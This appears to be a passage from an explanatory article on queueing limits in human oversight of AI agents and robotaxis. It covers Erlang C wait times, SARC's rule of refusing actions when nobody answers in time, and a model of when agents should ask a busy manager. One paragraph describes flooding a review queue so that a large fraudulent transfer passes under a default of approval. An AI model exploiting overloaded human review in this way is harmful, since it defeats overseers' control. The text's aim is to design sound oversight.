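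| Requests an hour | Chance of having to wait | Average wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41% | 1.2 minutes | 1.5% |
| 90 | 67% | 4.0 minutes | 13% |
| 95 | 83% | 9.9 minutes | 36% |
| 99 | 96% | 58 minutes | 82% |
| 100 or more | Almost certain in the end | Grows without limit | Almost all in the end |

When requests rise from 80 to 95 an hour, the work grows by about a fifth, but the average wait becomes eight times as long. Idle time lets the staff absorb requests that arrive in bunches. If a manager notices that ten people are idle for a fifth of the day and cuts two of them, the remaining eight can handle exactly 80 requests an hour, so with 80 arriving each hour the queue will never settle.

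Delays also continue after a short overload ends. If 130 requests an hour arrive for two hours, the staff fall 60 cases behind, and a new request waits about 36 minutes. When the rate drops back to 80, they clear only 20 of the old cases an hour, so the backlog lasts another three hours.

### Why one shared cause breaks the formula

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the time per case follows an exponential distribution with the same average for all staff, and that every request waits as long as necessary. These are fair approximations when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as odd cones in Phoenix and a fallen branch in Austin.

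A power cut violates the most important assumption, because it makes hundreds of cars request the same help within minutes. If all 70 staff were available and each took 30 seconds per request, they could handle 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about seven minutes, and it might need help again at the next unlit traffic light. The average number of requests over a year would still look manageable.

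One request for help can also lead to others, because a car waiting at a junction holds up the cars behind it, which may then need help too. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Freeing cars in order is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case, and it slows each case when the queue is longest.

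When many cases have the same cause, the best remedy is to decide once for all of them. Waymo's update does this by sending information about the power cut to the whole fleet. Similarly, if a courier's warehouse burned down and 400 of a shop's customers complained about missing parcels, one manager could decide to refund them all. Reviewing the complaints separately, at six minutes each, would take ten clerks four hours.

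A company can also limit the number of requests. Zoox told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Hiring has a more limited effect when the work keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Unlike the patent offices and courts Naito has in mind, a company that runs its own agents can choose how many requests its staff receive. Better software may also reduce the load. Waymo says its cars' requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

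### SARC: refuse if nobody answers in time

A company also needs a rule for requests that staff can't answer in time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, requires one for every action that an agent must refer to a person. The company has to state the action's reversibility window and compare it with the expected wait. If the wait is longer, the company can add staff, escalate earlier, forbid the action altogether or refuse it whenever nobody answers in time. Escalating earlier gives staff more time for each case, but Besanson notes that a stricter trigger sends them more cases.

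In SARC's example, a purchasing agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more. The software holds the order for up to 600 seconds while a manager decides, and cancels it if no decision arrives. Besanson argues that approving the order by default would remove oversight when staff are too busy to look. The Brazilian banks' holds on suspicious transfers have this weakness, since the money goes through when the hold expires.

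SARC's comparison uses the average wait, which can mislead. At 95 requests an hour in the earlier example, the average is 9.9 minutes, just inside a limit of 10 minutes (600 seconds). But 36% of requests would wait longer than the limit before anyone opened them. In practice the refusals would shorten the queue a little, but the software would still refuse many good orders that no manager had seen. A company should decide what share of refusals it can accept and compare the limit with the slowest waits.

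The reversibility window also doesn't cover the time an order spends on hold, because it starts only once someone has acted. During the hold, the harm that matters comes from delay, and it can be much greater or smaller than the harm of a wrong action. Besanson has tested SARC in a simulation of purchasing, where a refused order can usually be placed again the next day.

### A car in traffic, a held payment and a suspended seller

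A car that refuses to cross at a dark signal stands still in traffic, which can cause harm, as when it delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. A car therefore needs a default that leaves it somewhere safe. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes such a default for Aurora's driverless trucks. If the remote staff don't respond for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the staff, but a slow answer is different from a lost connection, and during the power cut cars idled while they waited for answers.

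The right default for an unanswered request depends on the question, so a single rule for all of them would be wrong for cars. Pulling over may be impossible in gridlock. At a dark signal, the car should probably treat the intersection as a four-way stop, which it can already do. At a school bus with its stop sign out, the car should stay put however long the answer takes.

Refusal works better for a held payment. If the money is going to a stranger's account and the bank can't recall it, cancelling is usually the smaller mistake because the customer can send it again. But cancelling every unanswered case is too cautious. When no analyst is available, the bank should approve or block the payment, whichever costs less. In the earlier fraud example, that means approving payments with a low chance of fraud.

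The argument for refusing more often is that criminals can exploit a default of approval. If a bank approves whatever its staff don't reach, a gang can flood the queue with suspicious small transfers and send a large one behind them. A bank could protect itself by approving only small payments by default and capping the total each account can receive this way.

For a marketplace seller, the effect of refusing unanswered requests depends on what was requested. If an agent proposes to suspend her and nobody is on duty, her account stays open. That is a reasonable default if the marketplace holds her payouts in the meantime, so that buyers can still get refunds. But if she is already suspended and asks for her account back, it stays closed. She then loses income every day because the company has too few staff, and the company has little reason to hire more.

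In that case the default should favour the seller. For example, the suspension could end after three days unless a person has reviewed and confirmed it. Some dishonest sellers would return when the queue was long, which is a reason to keep holding their payouts, but honest sellers would no longer bear all the losses from the delay. The company could fit this into Besanson's rule by treating each further day of suspension as an action that needs approval.

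### Several agents sharing one person

Defaults deal with questions that nobody answers. A company can also shorten the queue by changing when agents ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models a manager who oversees several agents, each making a different purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, it can search old records for that information or do other work, and it can also ask the manager. She is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can keep searching after asking, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

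Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. For an agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches, one for when to ask a person and one for when to stop searching while the question is waiting.

In the paper's example, there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. A search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager's answer costs 1. She is available in half of the periods. The agent should search again while waiting if the chance that the next search succeeds, multiplied by the cost it would save, exceeds 0.1. A successful search saves 3 in total, which is the cost of the manager's answer plus an average wait of two periods. After four failed searches, the chance is 4.3%, which is worth 0.13, so the agent searches again.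 After the fifth failure, the chance falls to 2.2%, which is worth 0.07, so the agent stops.

The threshold for asking depends mainly on the cost of interrupting the manager. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failure if the cost is 3, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At the highest cost, the agent therefore keeps searching past the point where it would have given up if the question were already waiting.

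Waymo's cars resemble the agent whose interruptions cause little disruption, because they ask for help early, even when they could proceed, and often resolve the question before anyone replies. The model also shows why this should change when staff are busy. If the manager were available in only one period in ten, the agent would have to search until seven attempts had failed, instead of five, before it stopped and waited.

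An agent that still has other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because the manager can answer while it works. In one example, adding a unit of other work raises the probability that the manager has to answer, from 50% to 75%, but asking at once is still the better policy. A company that rewards agents for asking rarely could therefore slow them down, although the approval fatigue seen with coding agents is a reason to keep some penalty for asking.

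The manager also can't choose the best question to answer by giving each one a fixed priority. In another example, purchase A is urgent, but its agent can probably find the answer in the records, while B's agent probably can't. With only these two, she should answer A first. If a third purchase arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third purchase.

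The exact solution takes too much computation for many agents, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible, and 18–31% below that of three common rules for when to ask for human help. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with real language models doing purchasing tasks.

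These savings depend on every answer from the manager or the records being correct, and on the system having the correct probabilities. The model also assumes that the agents' searches succeed or fail independently. If one missing file makes them all fail, the agents will all ask the manager for help at once, as Waymo's cars did, and her best response would be to find the file.
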